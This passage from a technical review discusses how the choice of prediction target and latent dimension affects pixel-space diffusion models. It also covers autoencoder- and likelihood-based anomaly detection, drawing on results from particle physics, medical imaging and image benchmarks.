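where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean image). It can predict x, ε or the velocity v = x − ε. Given z and t, any one of these determines the other two. For example, a predicted clean image x̂ gives the velocity

v̂ = (x̂ − z)/(1 − t),

which the sampler uses to take the next step. With an unlimited network the choice would make no difference. But if images lie near a low-dimensional manifold, a limited network can discard most of z and still predict x, whereas noise and velocity fill the whole space and leave nothing to discard.

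Li and He first tested this on two-dimensional data, which they mapped into 2, 8, 16 or 512 dimensions with a fixed random matrix. The network had five layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer, and was not given the matrix. Predicting the clean data worked in every case, but predicting noise or velocity went badly in 16 dimensions and failed completely in 512.

They then trained JiT on ImageNet with a network 768 units wide, the same as the number of values in a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. For comparison, they trained a similar model on 64-by-64 images with patches of only 48 values. The scores are FID with guidance.

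| Network predicts | 256×256 images, 768 values per patch | 64×64 images, 48 values per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8.62 | 3.55 |
| Noise | 372.38 | 3.63 |
| Velocity | 96.53 | 3.46 |

Changing the loss weighting or the noise levels did not make noise or velocity prediction work on the larger images. According to *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026), ADM-G is still the only model with public weights that predicts noise directly in the pixels of 256-by-256 ImageNet images. Later models avoid the problem by compressing the images, starting from a low resolution or predicting something else.

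With clean-image prediction, JiT even improved when Li and He added a bottleneck inside the network, passing each patch through a linear layer with fewer than 768 outputs. Using 32 to 512 outputs improved the FID by up to about 1.3, and training did not collapse even with 16. The number of values in a patch can also be much larger than the network's width. With the same width of 768 and a bottleneck of 128, JiT achieved an FID of 4.37 on 256-by-256 images, 4.64 on 512-by-512 images, and 4.82 on 1024-by-1024 images, whose patches have 12,288 values each.

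*One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) extends the approach to a model that turns noise into an image in one step. The network outputs a denoised image, which the method converts into an average velocity for the whole path. The model achieved an FID of 2.22 at 256 by 256 pixels and 2.48 at 512 by 512. In a repeat of the toy experiment, predicting the average velocity directly failed in high dimensions.

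### Averages and bandwidth

In *What kills v-prediction?*, Luo, Huang and Yao (2026) questioned the manifold explanation. The best clean-image prediction is an average over the images that could have produced the noisy image z, and this average need not lie on the manifold. If the data lie evenly around a circle and z is almost pure noise, the best prediction is the centre of the circle, which is far from all the data. *Pixel Mean Flows* had already acknowledged that denoised images can be blurry averages, but assumed that these averages also lie roughly on a low-dimensional manifold.

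Li and He's toy experiment shows that clean-data prediction benefits when the data occupy few linear directions. Their two-dimensional data lay in a flat plane, and any average of points in a plane is also in the plane. A manifold that curves through all D dimensions might not help in the same way, so the experiment cannot settle the matter.

Luo and colleagues applied principal component analysis to ImageNet patches of 768 values. The components' variances spanned more than six orders of magnitude. They then trained a JiT-sized network, 768 units wide, on only the first k components of each patch, removing the rest from both the images and the noise. The scores are FID without guidance.

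| Components kept (k) | 128 | 192 | 256 | 384 | 768 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity prediction | 33.99 | 36.49 | 38.75 | 47.41 | 149.07 |
| Clean-image prediction | 35.01 | 37.56 | 39.58 | 40.83 | 40.39 |

Velocity prediction was slightly better at k = 128 and failed only when the noise had as many dimensions as the network had units. The noise still fills every remaining direction at k = 128, so if velocity prediction failed because velocity lies off the manifold, it should have failed there too.

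Their explanation is that the network runs out of bandwidth. Take a direction in which the data have mean zero and variance λ. The best linear estimates multiply the noisy value z by

The coefficient is (tλ − (1 − t)) / (t²λ + (1 − t)²) for the velocity and tλ / (t²λ + (1 − t)²) for the clean image.

At t = 0.5, these factors are 0 and 1 when λ = 1, and about −2 and 0.0002 when λ = 0.0001. In such low-variance directions, of which patches have hundreds, a velocity network has to pass the noisy value through all its layers even though it contains almost no information about the image. A clean-image network can output roughly zero, because the formula for v̂ includes z separately from the network's output.

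Measurements inside the networks fit this account. In the velocity network trained on all 768 components, a linear map could recover the noisy input from most layers with an R² of about 0.95. In the clean-image network, the noisy input became harder to recover in deeper layers.

Velocity prediction also recovered when Luo and colleagues used a larger network or smaller patches. A model 1,024 units wide scored 33.43, and one with the original width and patches of 192 values scored 28.70. Neither change isolates the effect of width, because the wider model was also deeper and the smaller patches quadrupled the number of tokens. A cleaner test used a small decoder at the end of the network. The model scored 31.85 when the decoder had direct access to the noisy pixels and 186.16 when it did not.

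The repaired model, RiT, adds such a decoder and a shortcut that carries the noisy input straight to the output. This architecture scored 27.97 with velocity prediction and 28.49 with clean-image prediction. After full training with guidance, RiT scored 3.01, 2.06 and 1.79 at three sizes, compared with 3.66, 2.36 and 1.86 for JiT.

### The bottleneck theorem

Kim (2026), in *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models*, proved a lower bound on the prediction error caused by a linear bottleneck. If the network receives only m linear combinations of a noisy input with D values, it has no information about the noise in the other D − m directions. The noise in each of these directions has variance 1, so the squared error in predicting the noise is at least D − m. Kim proved the same bound for predicting velocity, assuming that the data lie on a flat subspace.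 The bound does not apply to predicting the clean data if the m combinations preserve that subspace.

For JiT's patches, which are compressed from 768 values to 128, the minimum error is 640/768 = 0.833 per value, and Kim measured 0.834 for noise prediction. The theorem also applies to the toy experiment in 512 dimensions, where 256 units must lose at least half of the noise. It does not explain the problem in 16 dimensions, where the network was wide enough to carry all the noise.

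It doesn't explain the largest failures on ImageNet either. Without a bottleneck, the floor is zero, and after long training, the average squared error of the denoised images was nearly the same for clean-image prediction (0.022) as for velocity prediction (0.026). Yet the FID was 5.7 for clean-image prediction and 140.6 for velocity prediction. Kim leaves this gap partly unexplained. Luo and colleagues plausibly suggest that a network exactly as wide as its patches can carry the noise but has little room left for anything else.

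Kim also trained a U-Net, whose skip connections carry the input past the narrow layers. On CIFAR-10 its best FID was 1.12 with velocity prediction and 2.20 with clean-image prediction. So the severe failures of velocity prediction are evidence about transformers with large patches rather than about photographs.

If a model can predict clean images with a good FID from only 128 linear combinations of each patch, photographic patches must be highly redundant. RiT supports this too, since its FID was better with a 128-wide bottleneck at the main network's input (27.97) than with a 768-wide one (30.45), even though it predicts velocity. But 128 numbers for each of 256 patches still allow 32,768 dimensions per image, and the redundancy is linear, so it would exist whether or not the images formed a manifold.

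The dimension of the generated images is even weaker evidence. Luo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a clean-image network with a bottleneck predicts the average value in each direction the bottleneck discards, given the values in the directions it keeps. Its samples then have at most as many dimensions as the bottleneck allows, even if real photographs vary independently in the discarded directions.

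### A wider network in PixelART

A result from another task favours Li and He's explanation. In *PixelART*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a pixel-space transformer to split a finished graphic design into editable layers. Each patch has 1,024 values, because the layers also record transparency. Velocity prediction failed with a network 768 units wide. It worked with a network 1,280 units wide and no bottleneck, but still trailed by 2.71 decibels on the separate layers and 2.47 on the recombined image, which means nearly twice the squared error.

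Jia and colleagues conclude that clean images are easier to predict, even when the network is wide enough, because they lie near a low-dimensional manifold. That may be right, but carrying 1,024 noise values through 1,280 units leaves only 256 units for everything else, so limited width could also explain the gap. The gap disappeared in Li and He's experiment with 48 values per patch, where the network was 16 times as wide as a patch. A much wider PixelART model would be a better test.

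Other results are mixed. In *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a pixel model that started from the weights of a latent diffusion model trained stably with both kinds of prediction, but clean-image prediction scored better throughout. *HyperDiT* (2026) warns that clean-image prediction can be unstable near the end of the process, where dividing by 1 − t magnifies small errors, and that the attention layers in its own model make this worse. The small advantages of one target over the other seem to depend on the architecture, and so far they are poor evidence for or against a manifold.

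### Scores with and without compression

*Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) presents the best of the recent pixel-space models without pretrained parts. The model replaces attention with layers that multiply values together, and keeps JiT's bottleneck and clean-image prediction. Roheda and colleagues also proved that polynomials can approximate the ideal denoiser on a manifold at a rate that depends on d* and not on D. The proof assumes that patches lie exactly on a smooth manifold, though they say that real images only lie near one. The model's good score therefore does not confirm the assumption.

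The table compares results on 256-by-256 ImageNet. LightningDiT is a diffusion model trained on the codes that Yao and Wang proposed, and SiD2 is an older pixel-space model that uses much more computation than JiT. Each model uses its own sampling settings.

| Model | What it generates | Values per image | Pretrained networks in training | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | SD-VAE codes | 4,096 | Yes | 2.27 |
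| LightningDiT | Aligned VAE codes | 8,192 | Yes | 1.35 |
| Zheng and colleagues | DINOv2 features | 196,608 | Yes | 1.13 |
| Pixel Mean Flows, one step | Pixels | 196,608 | Yes | 2.22 |
| JiT, largest | Pixels | 196,608 | No | 1.82 |
| RiT, largest | Pixels | 196,608 | No | 1.79 |
| Roheda and colleagues | Pixels | 196,608 | No | 1.48 |
| SiD2 | Pixels | 196,608 | No | 1.38 |

A model does not need a small latent space to achieve a good FID. The best model in the table has as many latent dimensions as the image has pixel values, and several pixel-space models beat DiT. The two models with the lowest FIDs both learned from DINOv2, so their lead may be due more to pretraining than to the number of latent dimensions.

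Compression doesn't necessarily save much computation either, because the amount of computation a transformer needs depends mostly on the number of tokens. DiT and the model of Zheng and colleagues both process 256 tokens per image. One pass takes 119 billion operations in DiT and 146 billion in the model of Zheng and colleagues, although its codes are 48 times larger.

Compression can hurt results on tasks that require exact pixels. When Jia and colleagues trained PixelART on an autoencoder's codes instead of on pixels, the recombined image was 5.57 decibels worse, which is about 3.6 times the squared error. Some of the loss may come from the new decoder they had to train for the codes. But autoencoders tend to lose details like small text and soft shadows, and their absence would hardly affect FID.

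## Latent dimension and anomaly detection by reconstruction error

A detector based on reconstruction error measures only the part of an input that the autoencoder fails to copy. For example, suppose a linear autoencoder with d = 2 is trained on three-dimensional Gaussian data centred on the origin, with variances of 4, 1 and 0.01. The best such autoencoder keeps the first two coordinates and sets the third to zero, so the squared error of a normal point averages 0.01. The point (0, 0, 1) has an error of 1, a hundred times the average, and the detector flags it. The point (40, 0, 0) is 20 standard deviations from the centre, but the autoencoder copies it perfectly, so its error is zero, below the average for normal points, and the detector misses it.

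A density over all three dimensions flags both points. The log-density of a normal point is on average 1.5 nats below the peak. For (0, 0, 1) the gap is ½ × 1²/0.01 = 50 nats, and for (40, 0, 0) it is ½ × 40²/4 = 200 nats.

The latent dimension d determines which anomalies the reconstruction error can reveal. With d = 3 the autoencoder copies every point, so all errors are zero and the AUROC is 0.5. With d = 1 it also loses the second coordinate, so the error of a normal point averages 1.01, and about a third of normal points have a larger error than (0, 0, 1). A good d is large enough for the autoencoder to copy normal data but small enough to leave out the directions in which anomalies differ, and a designer who has seen no anomalies doesn't know which directions those are.

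### The argument for a bottleneck

In *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders*, Farina, Nakai and Shih (2018) proposed using autoencoders to find unknown particles at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). They gave the usual reason for a bottleneck, that it stops the network from copying its entire input. They trained on 37-by-37 images of 100,000 ordinary jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collision, and tested on jets from top quarks and from gluinos, which are hypothetical heavy particles.

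They chose d without using known anomalies, because the purpose was to find unknown ones. They plotted the variance of each principal component and the average reconstruction error for each value of d. Both curves levelled off at around six dimensions, so they chose d = 6. As a check, they measured how many top-quark jets the detectors caught, and this also levelled off at around d = 6.

If detection levels off, extra coordinates did no visible harm, so the check supports six as a minimum more than as an optimum. Detection also depended on the type of autoencoder. With d = 6 and a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary jets, a convolutional autoencoder caught 70% of the top-quark jets and 77% of the gluino jets, while PCA caught 51% and 98%. PCA's error closely followed jet mass, which helped it detect the heavy gluinos.

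Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, put the argument for a bottleneck into mathematical form. In their network, one linear layer compresses 1,024 features into d latent coordinates and another expands them to 1,024 again. To copy every possible set of features, the two layers would need to satisfy

W₁W₂ = I,

where W₁ is a 1,024-by-d matrix and W₂ is d-by-1,024. That makes 1,024² equations with only 2 × 1,024 × d unknowns, from which Cai and colleagues conclude that copying is impossible when d is below 512. The rank argument that fixes the latent dimension of a flow gives a stronger result, that copying is impossible for every d below 1,024.

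The proof shows that an autoencoder cannot copy every input, but it may still copy a particular anomaly. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, since their own autoencoders reproduced some diseased regions.

### Distant points with no reconstruction error

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that some points far from all the training data have no reconstruction error at all. In PCA on centred data, the copy of a row vector x is xVVᵀ, where the d columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, so VᵀV = I. Choose any list c of d numbers and let a = cVᵀ. Then

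aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

so PCA copies a perfectly. The numbers in c can be as large as we like, which puts a as far from the data as we like. The point (40, 0, 0) is an example. The proof also covers linear autoencoders, since they come down to PCA.

Nonlinear autoencoders can fail in much the same way. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Far enough from the data in any one direction, no more units switch on or off, so the network acts as a linear map. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders with one latent coordinate on two-dimensional data, and found regions well outside the data where the networks reconstructed points almost perfectly. Sigmoid units mostly prevented this because they level off for large inputs. But when the data formed two clusters, a sigmoid autoencoder still had a strip of low error between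 them.

They also trained a convolutional autoencoder with two latent coordinates on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched the latent space for codes that decode to images the autoencoder reconstructs well. One such image resembled none of the three digits and had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. An autoencoder trained on 0 and 1 reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the error for normal images was at least 1.61.

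A latent dimension of 2 is far below any limit in the proof by Cai and colleagues, so a narrow bottleneck does not prevent this failure. However, Bouman and Heskes made these images with the decoder. The outputs of a decoder with two latent coordinates form a very thin set in the space of images, so an ordinary anomaly is unlikely to fall close to it. The more realistic danger is an anomaly that keeps the usual relationships between coordinates but has an unusual magnitude, such as a machine whose sensors all read ten times too high.

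The failures also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and sometimes disappeared after one pass through the data and returned after the next. They are hard to notice for someone who has only normal data. Some extrapolation is harmless, however. One region of low error with few training digits contained slanted 1s, which a good detector should accept.

### Removing the bottleneck

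If a bottleneck does not prevent an autoencoder from copying anomalies, a detector may not need one. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, tested this by widening the code and by adding skip connections that bypass it. Their narrow codes had a tenth or half as many coordinates as the input. Their wide codes had at least as many as the input, and up to twice as many for images and ten times as many for other data.

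They used eight small tabular datasets and two pairs of image datasets, with one dataset in each pair as normal data and the other as anomalies. They also used sensor readings from a hydraulic test rig with worn parts and from a metal-forging process that sometimes produced defective parts. They compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and three Bayesian autoencoders, which average over many settings of the network's weights. The table gives the AUROC of one Bayesian autoencoder, which is an ensemble of ten networks, and the average AUROC over all five types.

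| Data | Narrow code | Narrow code, skip connections | Wide code | Wide code, skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR against SVHN | 0.696 | 0.849 | 0.699 | 0.838 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.985 | 0.920 | 0.977 | 0.928 |
| Eight tabular datasets | 0.857 | 0.886 | 0.850 | 0.860 |
| Hydraulic rig | 0.938 | 0.961 | 0.928 | 0.963 |
| Metal forging | 0.839 | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.855 |
| Average over all types and datasets | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.867 |

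Widening the code alone made almost no difference to the ensemble. For the images, this is expected because the networks kept a layer of 100 units on each side of the code. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and even the narrowest code had about 307 coordinates. Without skip connections, the 100-unit layers were therefore the narrowest point in every CIFAR network, so comparing code widths did not test the effect of narrowing the bottleneck.

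The tabular data are a better test because the other hidden layers in those networks had four times as many units as the input. With a wide code, the ensemble's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.857 to 0.850, while the ordinary autoencoder's rose from 0.819 to 0.833. The best result, 0.919, came from another Bayesian autoencoder with a wide code and no skip connections. These networks were large enough to copy their inputs in full, but evidently did not learn to do so.

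Skip connections raised the overall average by 0.041, but all of this gain came from CIFAR against SVHN. Without that pair, they lowered the average from 0.879 to 0.876. The VAE's score on CIFAR against SVHN changed most, from 0.398 to 0.822. A score of 0.398 means that the VAE usually reconstructed house numbers better than the photographs it was trained on, probably because house numbers have less fine detail and even a blurry copy of them has low error. Skip connections probably helped by letting the network copy the detail in photographs too. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the narrow code without skip connections did best.

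Yong and Brintrup suggest that the network's nonlinearity and the randomness of its training keep it from learning to copy every input. They also cite earlier evidence that very wide autoencoders sometimes reproduce the nearest training example instead of the input, which would give anomalies large errors. They have no proof that this always happens, and they accept that copying may be easy to learn on some datasets.

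Medical images seem to be such a case. Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders*, trained a network with skip connections and 32,768 latent values on normal images of 128 by 128 pixels. With no other restriction, its AUROC averaged only 0.590 over seven datasets and was below 0.5 on two of them. Lesions often cover a small part of an otherwise normal image, whereas a house number differs from a CIFAR photograph almost everywhere. The medical networks also had more time to learn to copy, because they trained for at least 250 passes through the data, compared with 20 for Yong and Brintrup's image networks.

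### Which latent dimension detects best

Cai and colleagues varied the latent dimension d from 1 to 128 on two sets of chest X-rays and two sets of brain scans. They trained each autoencoder on healthy images only and scored it by AUROC.

| Data | d = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA chest X-rays | 0.665 | 0.675 | 0.729 | 0.694 | 0.675 | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.605 |
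| VinDr chest X-rays | 0.594 | 0.605 | 0.613 | 0.574 | 0.564 | 0.525 | 0.490 | 0.486 |
| Brain Tumor scans | 0.366 | 0.473 | 0.708 | 0.841 | 0.859 | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.865 |
| BraTS2021 scans | 0.728 | 0.772 | 0.794 | 0.810 | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.813 | 0.805 |

On the X-rays, four latent coordinates worked best, and using 128 lowered the score by more than 0.12. On the brain scans, a large d did little harm, but a very small one did a lot. Cai and colleagues argue that an ideal code would contain everything that varies between healthy images and nothing about lesions, and that brain scans need a larger d because healthy ones vary more than healthy X-rays.

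Farina and colleagues' method would have failed badly here, because on the RSNA X-rays the reconstruction error kept falling until d was around 512, over a hundred times the best value for detection. Cai and colleagues found the best values from the test results, which they call undesirable, since a real user would have no labelled anomalies.

They also note that their networks did not learn to copy everything even when d was above 512. No choice of d could have allowed this, because the layers next to the code had only 1,024 units and the images had 4,096 pixels.

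The choice of error measure may matter more than the latent dimension d. In benchmark results quoted by Hanaoka and colleagues, an autoencoder that compared images through the features of a pretrained network scored 0.875 on the RSNA X-rays, while the best pixel-based score in the same table was 0.729.

The cleanest test of whether d should equal the intrinsic dimension d* comes from particle physics, where the laws of motion fix d*. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues, 2025) simulated top quarks that decay into three particles and described each decay by nine momentum values. A top quark normally decays in two steps, each of which splits one particle into two. Each step can vary only in the direction of the split, which is a point on a sphere. The normal data therefore lie on a product of two spheres, with d* = 4. The anomalies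 were top quarks that decay into all three particles at once, which gives them five dimensions.

The autoencoders were trained only on normal decays. Some had three, four or five ordinary latent coordinates, and others had spherical latent spaces. The idealised events contain exact momenta, while the reconstructed events include the blurring from measuring jets.

| Latent space | Reconstruction error, idealised | AUROC, idealised | AUROC, reconstructed |
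|---|---|---|---|
| 3 coordinates | 0.0329 | 0.845 | 0.694 |
| 4 coordinates | 0.0026 | 0.942 | 0.725 |
| 5 coordinates | 0.0003 | 0.870 | 0.549 |
| Two spheres (4 dimensions) | 0.0019 | 0.947 | 0.732 |
| One sphere (5 dimensions) | 0.0003 | 0.861 | 0.545 |

Detection was best with four dimensions, although five gave a much lower reconstruction error. A product of two spheres does not fit into four coordinates without tearing or overlap, so an autoencoder with d = 4 reconstructs some normal decays poorly. With d = 5 it can reconstruct all of them, but it also has enough coordinates to describe the anomalies. The spherical latent space avoids both problems because it matches the shape of the normal data and has no extra dimension.

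The teapot photographs showed that a generative model sometimes needs d to exceed d*, but in a detector the extra coordinate can do more harm than the tear. The size of the effect probably depends on these anomalies having exactly one more dimension than the normal data. Choosing the spheres also requires a physicist's knowledge of the decay, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about photographs.

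Other recent comparisons also show reconstruction improving while detection gets worse. *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (Dillon, Harkin and Javed, 2025) described each simulated collision with 19 numbers and tried d = 4, 8 and 12. As d rose, an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error fell, but its AUROC generally got worse and varied more between training runs. The AUROC stayed stable or rose slightly for an autoencoder made of spiking units, which output only 0 or 1 at each of five time steps.

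Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection*, trained VAEs on brain scans of healthy people. They used latent dimensions d of 20, 64 and 256, and multiplied the KL term by a weight β between 0.1 and 100. Less restricted models, with a larger d or a smaller β, reconstructed healthy scans better but were worse at locating simulated signs of Alzheimer's disease. With d = 64, raising β from 1 to 50 increased the reconstruction error by about 10%, but it also raised the average precision, which measures how well the detector picks out the affected parts of the brain, from 48% to 56%.

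A designer who chose the model with the lowest error on healthy scans would thus have picked the worst detector. A VAE that could learn to add more noise to its less useful latent coordinates did better on both measures than the one with β = 50. This advantage may not carry over to diagnosis, because every model had an AUROC of about 0.81 when Senellart and colleagues used the models to separate 50 real patients from 50 healthy people.

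### Limiting information instead of dimension

The latent dimension only indirectly limits what an autoencoder can copy, because even a single real number can in principle carry unlimited information. The results for spiking units fit this view. With 12 latent units and five time steps, their code can take at most 2⁶⁰ values, so it holds at most 60 bits, far fewer than 12 standard floating-point numbers can hold.

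Hanaoka and colleagues directly limit how much information the latent values can carry. Their network squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1 and adds random noise of scale 1/ε, where the designer chooses ε. The noise limits how many levels the decoder can distinguish, whatever the encoder does. When ε = 10, each latent value carries at most about 2 bits, so all 32,768 together carry at most about 65,000 bits, half as many as the raw image. The network also adds noise to the skip connections, so no information reaches the decoder without it.

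Adding noise with ε = 1 to the code, which limits it to about 6,200 bits, raised the average AUROC of their network from 0.590 to 0.805. Training the network to remove random blobs added to the images gave 0.797 without any noise in the code, and combining the blobs with noise at ε = 10 gave 0.828. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which Dinomaly2 switches off random units in the bottleneck so that the decoder has to restore the missing information.

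These results show that a detector can have more latent coordinates than the input has pixels, provided something other than a small latent dimension stops it from copying its input. A VAE does something similar when it fills its surplus coordinates with noise. But the designer has to choose ε instead of d, and the best ε ranged from 1 to 30 across the seven datasets.

The best ε also casts doubt on Cai and colleagues' view that the best d was small for both sets of X-rays because normal X-rays are simple. The method of Hanaoka and colleagues worked best on one of those sets, VinDr, at ε = 30, the same value as for both sets of brain scans. The differences on VinDr were small, but the best limit evidently depends on the network and the anomalies as well as on the normal data.

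### Scoring the codes as well

The point (40, 0, 0) has no reconstruction error, but its code, (40, 0), is very unusual. An obvious remedy is to add a measure of how far the code lies from normal codes. Bouman and Heskes trace one version to Denouden and colleagues, who in 2018 used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in units of its standard deviation. For the Gaussian example, a suitable combined score is

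½ (z₁²/4 + z₂²/1 + ‖x − g(f(x))‖²/0.01),

where z₁ and z₂ are the latent coordinates. It gives 200 for (40, 0, 0) and 50 for (0, 0, 1), exactly the gaps in log-density from before. With the right weights, an autoencoder with two latent coordinates can therefore rank points just as the full-dimensional density does.

For nonlinear autoencoders nobody knows the right weights, and the codes need not follow a Gaussian. Some detectors ignore the reconstruction error and use only the codes. *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* (2026) applied several standard detectors to simulated spectra of exoplanet atmospheres, and each had a higher AUROC on an autoencoder's codes than on the spectra. In *A quantum-inspired spiking variational autoencoder for robust anomaly detection at the LHC* (2026), the best detectors scored within a few points of one another at every latent dimension. A much simpler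 score, the largest standardised latent coordinate, worked well only when d was 8.

Codes alone cannot reveal every anomaly either. The anomaly (0, 0, 1) has the code (0, 0), the most ordinary code possible. Bouman and Heskes warn that anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data. The blend of 0 and 1 that their autoencoder copied well had a code on the border between the two digits, so measuring its distance from the centre of all the codes would not flag it.

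### Normalized autoencoders

The training objective of an ordinary autoencoder rewards low error on normal data and says nothing about error elsewhere. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021), Yoon, Noh and Park addressed this with an energy-based model whose energy is the reconstruction error,

p(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z, with E(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²,

where Z is the integral of e^(−E(x)) over all possible inputs. Inputs with a low error are now probable. Since the total probability must be 1, the model cannot give a low error to everything.

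Training maximises the likelihood of the normal data. Each step lowers the error on the training data and raises it on samples that the model generates. If the autoencoder copies some kind of anomaly well, the model gives that anomaly a high density, so it tends to appear among the samples and training raises its error. The linear autoencoder in the Gaussian example could not be normalised, because its error is zero on an infinite plane, which makes Z infinite. For Z to be finite, the error has to grow far from the origin, and the detector can then flag (40, 0, 0).

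The normalized autoencoder is now a standard tool in particle physics, and Plehn, Butter and colleagues (2024) teach it alongside ordinary autoencoders and VAEs in *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists*. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, tested a variant on simulated semivisible jets, which contain ordinary particles and invisible dark matter. An ordinary autoencoder failed to detect these jets because it reconstructed them too well. The variant detected a wide range of them and outperformed the original normalized autoencoder.

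Even with a narrow bottleneck, a normalized autoencoder's anomaly score is a negative log-density over all D dimensions, up to a constant. The likelihood instability theorem therefore applies to it if normal data lie exactly on a thin surface. The CMS variant minimises the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the data instead of maximising likelihood. Its training therefore no longer favours ever higher density on the surface, which may partly explain why it was stable.

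## Latent dimension and anomaly detection by density

In the three-variable Gaussian example, a density over all dimensions flags both anomalies, including the one that reconstruction error misses. On photographs, detectors of this kind can do worse than guessing. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the flow Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested it on house numbers from SVHN. Held-out CIFAR-10 images scored 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers only 2.39, where a lower score means a higher density. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gives a typical house number about 10⁹⁹⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image, yet models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate house numbers.

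Glow trained on FashionMNIST clothing also assigned higher density to the wrong dataset, with 2.96 bits per dimension for clothing and 1.83 for MNIST digits, where fewer bits mean higher density. A VAE and PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, failed on both pairs of datasets too. The failure goes only one way, since a Glow trained on house numbers does not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs. Stopping the training on CIFAR-10 early would not have helped, because the house numbers had the higher density throughout.

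A flow's log-density is the sum of a latent term and a determinant term. The latent term was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, as it should be, but the determinant term was higher by a larger margin. Nalisnick and colleagues then trained flows whose determinant is the same for every input. These flows also failed, so the determinant cannot be the whole cause.

### The failure in newer models

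Better models have not solved the problem. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) tested a residual flow, which has no coupling layers. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tested a continuous flow trained by flow matching. The table gives the AUROC of a detector that flags low-likelihood images. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces.

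| Training data | Anomalies | Residual flow | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.105 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.179 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.496 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.728 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | – |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Both models still fail almost completely on house numbers. The residual flow did fairly well on clothing against digits, where Glow had failed, so results on that pair depend more on the model or the preprocessing. Preprocessing alone can determine the result. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged and 0.502 when the larger ones were shrunk.

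Bomatter and colleagues also damaged CIFAR-10 images in various ways and tried to detect the damage from the likelihood. The AUROC was 1.00 for added Gaussian noise but 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast. A blurred image usually had a higher likelihood than an undamaged one.

The same thing happens with recordings of brain activity. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that smoothing the signals raised their likelihood, with the largest increase at the heaviest smoothing, and that segments with completely flat channels also had high likelihood. A flat channel probably means a faulty electrode, which a detector should catch.

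### High density with almost no probability

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the probability of generating an image from a region is the region's density multiplied by its volume. If simple images lie near a surface of lower dimension than the training data, their region can have so little volume that a model almost never generates them, even though it gives them very high density.

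Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, with centres far apart. The normal component is wide in two directions and thin in one. The OOD component is wide in one direction and thin in two, and has a very small weight. Let the wide standard deviation be 1, the thin one 10⁻⁸ and the OOD weight 10⁻⁶. Each component's peak density is its weight divided by the product of its standard deviations, up to a constant shared by both.

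| Component | Weight | Product of standard deviations | Relative peak density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | almost 1 | 1 × 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ |
| OOD | 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁰ |

The OOD centre has 100 times the density of the normal centre, but only one sample in a million comes from the OOD component.

With more dimensions, the surfaces can be much thicker. Suppose the OOD surface has 50 fewer dimensions than the normal one, and the model's density is ten times narrower in each of the missing directions. This raises the OOD density by a factor of 10⁵⁰. Even if the model assigns the whole OOD region a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, so that it will practically never generate a sample there, the density in that region is still 10¹⁰ times that of normal data.

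This explains why the failure goes only one way. If a model trained on house numbers assigned high density across the many directions in which photographs vary, it would also assign photographs a large probability and would therefore generate them.

It also explains why training does not prevent the failure. Assigning a probability of 10⁻⁶ to the wrong region lowers the average log-density of the training data by only about 10⁻⁶ nats. But training does not favor a spike there either, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason why the spike falls on house numbers.

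### Requiring a high dimension as well

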